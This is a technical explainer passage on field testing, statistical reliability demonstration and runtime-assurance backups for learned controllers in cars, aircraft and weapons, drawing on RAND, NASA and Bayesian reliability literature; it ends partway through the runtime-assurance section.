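# Field testing and monitoring of learned controllers in safety-critical systems

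## What a learned controller is and why it is hard to test

A learned controller is software that decides, or directly shapes, how a physical machine moves. Its developers train it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Learned controllers steer cars, aircraft, boats and weapons, whose failure can kill people. Engineers have established methods for showing that an ordinary braking computer or autopilot is safe enough, but most of these methods start with a document stating what the software must do, and training doesn't produce one. Much of the evidence about a learned controller therefore has to come from running the machine in the conditions where people will use it (field testing) and from continuing to watch it after they start using it (monitoring).

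To train a learned controller, developers choose a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. They feed it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the ones they wanted, and adjust the parameters to reduce the gap until it stops shrinking. In supervised learning, each example comes with its right answer, such as whether an image contains an obstacle. In reinforcement learning, the software makes a series of choices, often in a simulator, and receives a score for the whole task rather than a right answer for each step. Both methods produce a long list of numbers, and an engineer could read all of them without learning when a car will brake. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), these numbers generally have no simple meaning in terms of the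 problem, which already disrupts traditional test practice.

### The control loop

A self-driving car approaches a mattress lying in its lane. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) take readings. Software locates the car on the road, detects the mattress, predicts whether anything nearby will move, chooses a path and a speed, and converts that choice into brake pressure and steering angle. The brakes slow the car, and the sensors take new readings from its new position. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a driving pipeline of this kind, in which a separate check can approve or reject the planned motion before it reaches the brakes. Military testers know this cycle as the observe-orient-decide-act loop, an older model of decision-making.

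The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that delay, noise or poor calibration in one stage of a control loop can grow into problems in all the others. The controller's outputs also affect its later inputs. For example, a car that brakes late sees an obstacle from closer up and at a higher speed than the careful drivers in its training recordings did. Replaying recorded video through the software cannot expose this problem, because the recording does not change in response to the software's actions.

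Controllers differ in how much of the control loop is learned. In some, only perception uses a trained network. The network might output that an object is in the lane 40 metres ahead, and hand-written rules then determine how the car responds. Testers can compare that output with measurements of the actual scene and examine the rules as they would any other program. If the planner is also a trained network, testers can still inspect the perception output, but no written rule governs the car's response to it. An end-to-end controller uses a single network to turn camera pixels into brake commands. If the car fails to stop for an object, testers may have no intermediate output to show whether the network missed the object or detected it but didn't brake.

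### Learned and autonomous

"Autonomous" and "AI" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Autonomy means that somebody has delegated a task to a machine, and learning is one way of getting the machine to do it. The Department of Defense gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle with a trained vision component, a route planner that may follow complicated hand-written rules, and a third component that combines their outputs to brake and steer. An autonomous vehicle can also work without any machine learning, and a car with a human driver can have a learned controller, such as a trained emergency brake.

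The Department of Defense treats AI built from hand-written rules as "just software", with the usual problems of software testing and no new ones. Whether to use learning is a design choice that can change partway through a project, so a test plan written for a hand-coded planner may no longer fit if the developer replaces that planner with a trained one.

Some controllers also keep adapting after release. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays as it was designed, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. Test results for a learning controller apply only to the version that existed at the time of the test. The Department of Defense considers such systems not yet widespread. In a simpler arrangement, the developer occasionally replaces a fixed controller with a retrained one, but this also makes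 testing difficult.

### Four difficulties with a car that must brake

The requirement "The car shall brake for obstacles" is easy to write but almost useless for testing, because it doesn't define an obstacle. The car should brake for a mattress but not for an empty plastic bag, since a hard stop for the bag could cause a crash from behind. Engineers can add a list of objects, but the car will eventually encounter something that is not on it. The Department of Defense describes how such efforts tend to fail, using the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Either the team adds so much detail that the requirements conflict (touch nothing, but grasp the tool), or it removes whatever looks untestable and leaves the designer with almost no requirements to work from. Human operators never needed a complete list, because everyone could rely on them to fill in what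 was left unstated.

A reviewer could not trace even a perfect requirement to specific lines of a trained network's code. In a hand-written program, a reviewer can find the lines that compare the distance to an obstacle with the distance needed to stop. A trained network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and what makes the car brake is in the parameters. If most obstacles in the training images cast a shadow, the network may have learned to rely on shadows, and nobody would discover that by reading the code. The FAA acknowledges that conventional aviation methods assume that the designer can explain the whole design.

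Developers can still specify how close a learned controller's outputs must come to the right ones, with what confidence, and over what range of inputs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the US regulator expects applicants to set such requirements and then show that the deployed system meets them. Testers can check these requirements only by running the system on a great many inputs.

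A car can fail to brake for an obstacle even when every part works. The camera, processor and brakes may all be sound, and the network may run exactly as trained, but it classifies a mattress on the road as a patch of pale road, so the car does not brake. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as built but are not good enough. Parts that are adequate individually can also be dangerous together. For example, a planner that uses dry-road braking distances will stop the car too late on a wet road, even if the brakes meet their wet-road specification.

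Failures without a fault are hard to recognise, even afterwards, because no component signals an error. Salako and Muhammad illustrate this with an invented log. In one entry, the car is travelling at 14.5 metres per second (about 52 km/h) and closing at 7.3 metres per second on an object 20.9 metres ahead, which leaves just under three seconds before impact. The safety check should intervene but does not, and someone has to review what happened next to mark this as a failure. Needless braking is harder to judge, because the absence of harm after the car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts must reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the reliability of their verdict depends on their model of the road.

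A third difficulty is predicting how a learned controller will behave between tested conditions. A car's stopping distance changes smoothly with speed, so an engineer who measures it at 40 and 60 km/h can estimate it at 50. If moving the input by a distance *d* never changes the output by more than *L* × *d*, then the output at any untested condition is within a known error of the output at the nearest tested one. For a trained network, *L* may be too large for this bound to be useful. A slightly lower sun or a little sensor noise can change the output from "mattress" to "road". The Department of Defense warns that such failures can occur anywhere in the range of normal use, not only at extremes of weather or speed. It adds that testers usually have no theory to predict where, whereas aircraft designers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound.

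Bezzecchi and colleagues dispute the idea that these outputs are random or unpredictable, arguing that similar inputs bring consistent responses. That seems a fair description of typical behaviour, but it does not help much with the rare case where the output flips. Testers cannot rerun that exact case in the field, since no two drives towards the mattress produce the same pixels. The Department of Defense advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can estimate the average from a planned grid of conditions. They have to search for the worst case, using each result to choose a next test that is more likely to fail. Mathematical analysis can sometimes also put a limit on a trained network's worst error.

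Finally, the developer fixes the problem by adding mattress images to the training data and retraining the neural network, the usual kind of trained function. In hand-written software, an engineer would change a few lines, trace what depends on them and retest only those parts. But every input uses every unit of a neural network to some degree, so changing the parameters to handle mattresses also changes the response to pedestrians, lorries and empty road. Most of these side effects will be tiny, but a tiny change in the parameters, like a tiny change in the image, can change an output from "brake" to "continue".

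After revising a model, developers may therefore need to repeat both verification (checking that it meets its stated requirements) and validation (checking that it meets its users' needs), as the Department of Defense advises. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that European regulators want an impact analysis even when a developer moves a network to different hardware without changing its parameters.

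### What a test result refers to

A count of failures means little unless the reader also knows the conditions in which the system ran. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is approved to work, including places, weather, speeds, traffic and, for a weapon, enemy action. Engineers who work on automated driving call it the operational design domain. The operational profile is how often each of those conditions occurs in use. Two cities can fall inside the same operating domain and have quite different profiles.

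The failure rate is the number of dangerous failures per mile, per hour or per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. The overall rate per demand is the sum of the rates in each condition, each multiplied by that condition's share of demands, so it can depend heavily on the profile. Suppose a car misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in good conditions and 1 in 100 on wet nights. If a tenth of its obstacles appear on wet nights, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0019 per demand. In a rainier place where half of its obstacles appear on wet nights, the same car has a rate of 0.0055, nearly three times as high.

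Testers also have to decide what counts as one demand. A controller that replans many times a second might give dozens of wrong outputs while approaching a single mattress, but these aren't really separate failures. Salako and Muhammad count each decision of the safety check as a demand, and concede that treating successive decisions as independent is at best an approximation.

Tests also differ in purpose. Engineers run developmental tests while they are still building a system, to find and fix faults. In an operational test, ordinary users operate the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works for its purpose. The terms come from military procurement, but the distinction also applies to cars. On a closed track, engineers can repeatedly drag a mattress into the lane at dusk, in the wet, because they suspect the car will fail to detect it. The failure rate in these runs does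 not directly measure the failure rate on the road, since the engineers chose the runs for difficulty. The Department of Defense now wants to replace its sequence of separate test stages with overlapping, continuous testing, because software can change weekly or even daily. Even when the two kinds of test overlap in time, fault-finding runs are still not a sample of ordinary use.

### Which older methods still work

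Code review and requirement tracing, which links each requirement to the code that carries it out, are much less effective inside the trained network. When the SAE International and EUROCAE committee presented *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), its draft standard for machine learning in aviation, it accepted that the detailed design produced by training has no such direct link. Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, is even less useful because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can score 100 per cent. Component reliability figures, such as the mean time between failures, suit parts that wear out or break at random. Software does not wear out, and the Department of Defense considers errors in a trained model's outputs unpredictable in both timing and size.

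The same methods remain useful in the rest of the car. Brake pumps and cameras still break, and the SAE International and EUROCAE draft treats the hardware that supports a trained model as ordinary hardware with random failures. Established software checks still apply to the code that runs the network, but developers must also confirm that the network performs on the assembled system as it did in training. They can use tracing in a new way, to link each released version to the data and training run that produced it. Investigators can then work back from a missed mattress to images missing from that data.

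Hazard analysis is the traditional safety method that carries over best to learned controllers. It identifies which failures would hurt people and how badly, and a car that does not stop is just as dangerous whether the cause is a snapped cable or a strange set of parameters.

All this still leaves too little evidence about the trained component itself. The August 2025 draft left out aviation's two most demanding assurance levels, which cover functions whose failure would be catastrophic or close to it. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report the US regulator's complaint that the draft focuses more on how developers build the model than on the model they deploy. A controller whose failure could kill people therefore needs trials of the finished machine as well as a well-run development process.

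### The order of work

Developers begin with a reliability claim, which is a failure rate for a stated operating domain and profile. They then work out how much testing would support it, which is often more than anyone could drive. So they add safeguards: a runtime monitor that checks the controller while it operates, a simpler backup controller that can take over, and a way to detect inputs unlike the training data. They test the system in simulation, then in supervised trials with a safety operator ready to take control. If the results hold up, they release the system in stages, starting with a few vehicles and places, and monitor the fleet for failures that did not appear in any trial.

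Armed forces can follow the same order, but it is much harder for them because the enemy is part of a weapon's operating domain and is absent from trials. Testers have to imitate combat as closely as they can, and the surest way to check the imitation is to compare trial results with how the weapon later performed in war.

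## Stating the reliability claim and working out how much testing it needs

Nobody can test the claim that a car is "as safe as a human driver", because it leaves open which harm to count, which drivers to compare with and how much doubt to accept. A testable version might be that, with 95 per cent confidence, this release of the software causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on the streets of a named city in any weather except snow. This version specifies a harm (deaths), a unit of exposure (miles), an operating domain (the city and weather), an upper bound on the failure rate and a confidence level. A developer who leaves any of these open will be tempted to choose whatever makes the car look best after seeing the results.

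### Choosing the terms of the claim

The length of a test depends largely on which harm it measures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) takes its benchmarks from American roads in 2013, which had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A test fleet can accumulate crashes fairly quickly, but a low crash rate is weak evidence about deaths, because a car could have few minor collisions and still kill people in rare situations. People also fail to report many injuries and minor crashes. The true rates may be nearer 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles, so comparing a developer's complete crash log with the reported rates would make its cars look worse relative to human drivers than they are.

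A reliability claim should measure exposure in a unit that reflects when the danger arises. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure per demand for one that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. Because flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, the paper suggests that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. With an hourly rate, an airline could improve its figure just by flying longer routes. A car developer could similarly improve a rate per mile by adding easy motorway miles, unless the claim also specifies the operational profile.

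The benchmark has to fit the operating domain too. Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere. That rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. The benchmark also changes over time. The US road death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the improvement since then came from better-built cars. A learned controller that matches the drivers of 2013 may be worse than human drivers by the year it goes on sale.

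Aviation targets are much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini say the most frequently quoted figure is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), although the civil requirement they cite formally excludes software faults. They point out that this still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The American road death rate is about 270 per billion hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. The road figure counts deaths and the aviation figure counts failures of a single system, but the gap is large enough to matter for testing.

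Littlewood and Strigini observed that safety requirements for weapons are often lower than for similar civil systems. Designers trade protection against faults, which favours simple, conservative designs, against protection from the enemy, which favours sophisticated ones. A learned weapon also needs at least two separate claims, because a single reliability figure hides the difference between how often it succeeds per shot and how often it attacks something it shouldn't. A 90 per cent success rate might be excellent, but attacking the wrong thing in one launch out of ten would be intolerable.

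### How long a test without failures must be

Let *p* be the probability of a failure on any one mile. The probability of completing that mile safely is 1 − *p*, and if the miles are independent of each other, the probability of completing *n* of them safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now suppose that the car is exactly as bad as the bound allows. A long enough run without a failure would then be unlikely, and the tester chooses *n* so that its probability is no greater than some small number α:

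(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is about −ln α / *p*. For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln α is 2.996, which gives a rule that testers can remember:

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99 per cent confidence and 0.7 at 50 per cent, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. A developer can therefore shorten the test by more than three-quarters just by lowering the confidence level from 95 to 50 per cent, which is one reason to fix that level in advance.

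In this sense, 95 per cent confidence means that a car worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that the car has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs to know how plausible it was before the test that the car met the bound.

| Claim | Bound on failures | Test without a failure, at 95 per cent confidence |
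|---|---|---|
| Weapon that succeeds on 90 per cent of shots | 1 in 10 shots | 29 shots |
| Emergency system that acts on demand | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Car: reported crashes | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Car: reported injuries | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Car: deaths | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Aircraft: catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) |

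Kalra and Paddock's best-known result is the 275-million-mile figure for deaths. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles when they published, less than 0.5% of that distance. Commercial fleets have since grown much larger, but they drive most of their miles after the decision to release the system.

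Weapon trials are short because each shot may destroy an expensive missile and its target. If a weapon succeeds in all ten shots of a trial, the tester needs the exact formula, because the shortcut 3/*p* is inaccurate for so few shots. Solving *R*¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a success rate *R* of 0.741, so the trial shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate exceeds 74 per cent. Showing that it exceeds 99 per cent would take 299 consecutive successes.

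Tests that allow no failures often reject good systems. A weapon with a true success rate of 90 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of ten successes in a row. A car that kills half as often as human drivers has a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The tester therefore needs to know what happens when a failure occurs.

### What one failure does

With failures allowed, the tester adds up the probabilities of every result at least as good as the one observed. For up to *k* failures in *n* trials, the condition becomes

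Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways of placing *i* failures among *n* trials. With one failure, the sum has two terms, (1 − *p*)ⁿ and *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and for small *p* the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.74. A car with one death must therefore drive about 435 million miles, instead of 275 million, to support the same bound. If the death comes on the last of the 275 million miles, the data support only a bound of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, which happens to be the American rate of 1994.

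Nine successes in ten shots show that the weapon's success rate is above 61 per cent. Raising that lower bound back to 74 per cent takes 17 shots in total, with only one miss.

Testers also need to decide beforehand what they will do after a failure. Suppose a developer plans a 275-million-mile test, has one death and then decides to continue to 435 million miles. A car whose death rate is exactly at the bound now has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing at one distance or the other, rather than 5 per cent. That chance rises with every further extension, and a developer who may always extend the test can eventually claim almost any result. The written claim should therefore state the number of permitted failures and the stopping rule.

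### Where testing alone runs out

Showing that a failure rate is below a fixed bound is the easiest statistical task. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent. The fleet would need to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for their 100 cars. If a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference. The distance grows as the difference shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles for a car that is only 5 per cent safer.

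They concluded that test-driving before release cannot establish safety with respect to deaths. That conclusion is sound for deaths but weaker for lesser harms, for which the required distances are large for a test fleet but not unreasonable. By their own figures, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no worse than the human one, and showing a 20 per cent improvement would take 161 million miles.

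The problem is far worse in aviation, as engineers knew long before there were learned controllers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would be 114 years, and they noted that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of such systems.

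They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend held perfectly, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the remaining faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. They explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less.

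The other way is to let several programs vote. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. That figure comes from multiplication, so no one would need to test for it directly. But programmers tend to find the same inputs difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli review, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicts. A team could run its versions for 100 years without seeing a joint failure and still overestimate the combined reliability a thousandfold. The only way to measure directly how rarely the versions fail together is to test the combination, which brings back the original problem.

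Littlewood and Strigini's limit is more general. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without a failure, their model gives a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) that it will survive another *s* hours. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must either watch for a billion hours or begin with strong reasons to trust the program.

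Software reliability may still be worth measuring despite these results. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that it can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though not in every case. Where it can be, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic systems, takes a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

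The limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Readers have often attributed a fixed limit to Littlewood and Strigini, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they deny ever setting one in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computing has moved the limit, because engineers can now simulate very long tests. The doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the software that checks the results catches every failure.

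### Counting what was known before the test

The calculations so far ignore everything that engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. They require 275 million miles of testing whether or not the car has a thoroughly verified emergency-stop system. Bayesian inference can take that knowledge into account. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing the test results if that rate were the true one. Rescaling the products to add up to one gives the posterior, which is the assessor's probabilities after the test.

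Choosing the prior is the hard part, because no one can justify a separate probability for every possible death rate. Analysts often pick a curve that makes the mathematics easy. The curve's shape hardly matters when the data contain plenty of failures, but it can decide the answer when they contain none. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method assumes the least favourable prior consistent with those statements. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to cars, where some failures are to be expected.

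1. The assessor names an engineering goal, ε, which is a failure rate well below the bound *p*. In the example, ε is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than human drivers.
2. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets this goal. Here θ is 0.9. The assessor also sets a floor, the lowest failure rate any car could have given that tyres burst and engines fail. Here it is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.
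3. Out of all the priors that fit these statements, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the bound after the test. If no one has died, this prior puts the whole 0.9 exactly at ε and the other 0.1 just above *p*. Within the range that meets the goal, ε is the rate that a clean record supports least. Just above *p* is where an unacceptable car is hardest to expose.
4. The assessor updates this prior with *n* miles without a death. The confidence that the failure rate is within the bound is then at least

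θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The result is easier to follow in odds. A confidence of 0.9 that the car is good means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence means 19 to 1. Each safe mile multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − *p*), which is very slightly above one. Raising the odds from the first value to the second therefore takes ln(19/9)/(*p* − ε) miles, or about 69 million. Zhao and colleagues compare this figure with RAND's 275 million.

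The saving depends on the starting belief. The same formula gives 476 million miles when θ is 0.1, far more than RAND's figure, and about 273 million when θ is 0.5, almost the same as RAND's.

Under this method, testing can also never support a bound stricter than ε, however far the car drives, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better. A developer who wants to claim that a car is a thousand times safer than human drivers needs evidence for that before the test.

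Deaths during testing sharply increase the mileage required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a fuller treatment by the same group, gives two examples with θ still at 0.9. After one death, supporting a bound of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior. After 43 deaths, supporting a bound of 0.872 takes 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion with the flat prior. Applying the paper's formula to the original bound of 1.09 shows that one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion.

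This happens because, after a death, the worst-case prior places the 0.9 at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ instead of at ε. A death is almost impossible at that floor, so it counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car is good, and it takes a very long safe run to restore confidence in it. The floor had no effect on the 69 million miles, but it strongly affects the mileage needed after a death, so an assessor should justify it as carefully as the other numbers.

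### Does the prior do all the work?

In the 69-million-mile case, the saving comes largely from the assumption rather than the driving. The assessor starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 (95 per cent), so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. An assessor who started at 95 per cent would need no road test. Even a car no safer than the average human driver has a 47 per cent chance of covering 69 million miles without a death.

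The argument therefore depends on justifying the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and asking how many later proved free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini provide a way to work out how many earlier systems this requires. If a development method has succeeded in *n* projects out of *n*, and the assessor started with no opinion, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 0.9 therefore takes eight earlier projects, all comparable and successful. But confirming by road testing alone that even one earlier car met the goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that justifying a strong enough prior "remains an unsolved problem".

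In practice, they suggest basing the belief on something other than the learned controller. A simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop does not need machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. If that subsystem would prevent most deaths whatever the learned controller did, some of the confidence in conventional engineering carries over to the whole car.

The argument for the method is that it makes the prior belief explicit. A regulator who doesn't share the developer's 90 per cent confidence can put in 50 per cent and see how many miles would be enough. Leaving out prior knowledge also doesn't make an analysis neutral. A Bayesian who treats every failure rate between zero and one as equally likely arrives at RAND's 275 million miles to within a mile, but that prior assigns a 50 per cent probability to the car killing someone on more than half of its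 miles. A classical statistician would reply that the RAND calculation uses no prior, and that its 5 per cent error rate holds whatever the truth about the car. Both points are fair, and an assessor can report the conservative figure together with the classical one so that readers can see how much the result depends on belief.

Some engineers prefer not to put probabilities on design faults because people can easily deceive themselves with the numbers. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that relying on good practice instead has the same problem, but less visibly. Anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequencies.

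A conservative analysis can also go wrong if it uses a worst-case prior meant for a different question. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. An analyst who uses either prior to answer the other question gets an answer that is too optimistic but believes it is cautious.

The choice of method matters much less when the target is modest. If a farm vehicle's bound is one failure in 1,000 miles and its goal is one in 10,000, conservative inference with θ at 0.9 needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles. The classical method needs about 3,000, which is still few enough for a developer to drive.

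### When test results are not independent

All these formulas multiply the probabilities of separate miles or shots, which is correct only if the results are independent. Software failures often cluster. A car that enters fog stays in it for some time, and one error can corrupt the software's internal state and make another more likely. The effect is worst in small trials. If a crew fires ten missiles on one clear afternoon at the same kind of target, the conditions of that day may decide all ten results. In the extreme case the crew has in effect run one trial, and one success in one trial shows only that the success rate exceeds 5 per cent, whereas ten independent successes would show that it exceeds 74 per cent.

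Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, built doubts of this kind into conservative Bayesian inference. The two unknowns in their model are the probability that any given execution fails and the probability that an execution fails if the previous one did. If the two are equal, the executions are independent, and if the second is larger, failures cluster. The assessor states how probable clustering is, and the method again takes the worst case.

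In one example, an assessor is 75 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tests are independent, each success raises confidence in that claim. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence rises, peaks and then declines, even if every test succeeds.

A system that fails once in 100,000 demands on average has almost no chance of surviving a million without a failure, so a perfect record of that length is suspicious. Every test may have been easy, or the checking software may have missed failures. The longer the run, the more likely these explanations become compared with the system passing a sound test. An assessor has to rule them out with other evidence, for instance by planting known failures to see whether the checking software reports them.

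Confidence does not decline in this way for a system simple enough to have no faults, because such a system can run for any length of time without failing. Even so, an assessor who assigns a probability of 70 per cent to "no faults" and 10 per cent to clustering can never be more than about 87.5 per cent confident. Salako and Zhao have nuclear protection systems in mind here and do not expect the software of a self-driving car to be free of faults.

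In the driving example, a few failures allow confidence to keep rising because they show that the tests and checks can produce a failure. However, each further failure requires much more driving, and consecutive failures require even more. If the assessor's belief in clustering is strong compared with their belief that the system is good, no amount of testing will help. It makes sense to do this calculation before paying for the trial.

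### When the operational profile or the software changes

Because the failure rate depends on the operational profile, a car could pass a valid test in a dry city and still be unfit for a rainy one. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is for software, so they saw no reliable way to convert a test result from one environment to another.

Zhao and colleagues partly answer the question of how much testing in one city can support a reliability claim in another. Suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and that its developer wants to make the same claim, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no new miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the car needs about 19 million new miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about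 170 million, more than the first city required from scratch, because the strong belief in the engineering goal applied only to the first city, and an 80 per cent belief in similarity is a poor replacement for it. Small doubts about whether two places are alike can therefore add millions of miles of testing, so a developer should gather evidence about traffic and weather before relying on miles from elsewhere.

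The same mathematics applies when the developer changes the software but keeps testing in the same city. Strictly, each new release sets the count of failure-free miles back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to trust a fix seems to be to run the system for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Zhao and colleagues point out that a forecast extrapolated from a history of steady improvement would not reflect a disastrous update until the next failure. A developer who spends 12.5 years driving 275 million miles will have replaced the controller many times, so no single version will have driven the full distance.

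Zhao and colleagues give one argument for adding up miles across releases. If a fixed, conventionally verified safety subsystem catches nearly all of the learned controller's dangerous mistakes, the car's overall death rate may stay roughly constant while the controller changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a retrained controller makes different mistakes, and the subsystem may be worse at catching them. Later evidence from fleets can support or undermine the argument.

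## Fitting a backup that takes over from the learned controller

A developer who can't test a learned controller for long enough may be able to add a simpler backup controller and verify that one instead. Engineers call this runtime assurance. In a car, the learned controller proposes a command, and a runtime monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the car to a safe stop after the command is carried out. If it could, a switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the switch passes on a command from the backup, which may do nothing except brake.

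The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, and assumes nothing about what the learned controller outputs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers can therefore retrain the learned controller without verifying the other parts again. The paper also warns that developers still need some confidence in the learned controller itself, even with runtime assurance.

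The classic design for such a backup is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. The backup doesn't have to match the learned controller's abilities. Simplex also differs from having several programs vote, which works badly when they fail on the same inputs. A summary by Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, gives Sha's conclusion that a simple and reliable core matters more than how much the program versions differ.

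### States from which the backup can recover

A state is a description of the machine at one moment. For a car approaching a wall, distance and speed are enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, so it breaks no safety rule, but no brakes could save it. The recoverable states are those from which the backup, if it took over now and kept control, would never break a rule. Let *C* be the set of states that break no rule, and let φ(*t*; *x*) be the state that the backup would reach *t* seconds after taking over in state *x*. The recoverable set is then

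*R* = {*x* : φ(*t*; *x*) is in *C* for every *t* ≥ 0}.

No computer can simulate every future moment, so designers look for a state where the machine can stay indefinitely. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can settle into a safe orbit. If the backup reaches such a state without breaking a rule on the way, the starting state is recoverable.

Suppose that the car's backup brakes in a straight line with deceleration *a*. From speed *v*, the car stops within *v*²/(2*a*) metres. It also travels *vτ* metres during the delay *τ* before the brakes respond, and the obstacle may be *e* metres closer than the sensor reports. The state is recoverable if the measured distance *d* satisfies

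*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*.

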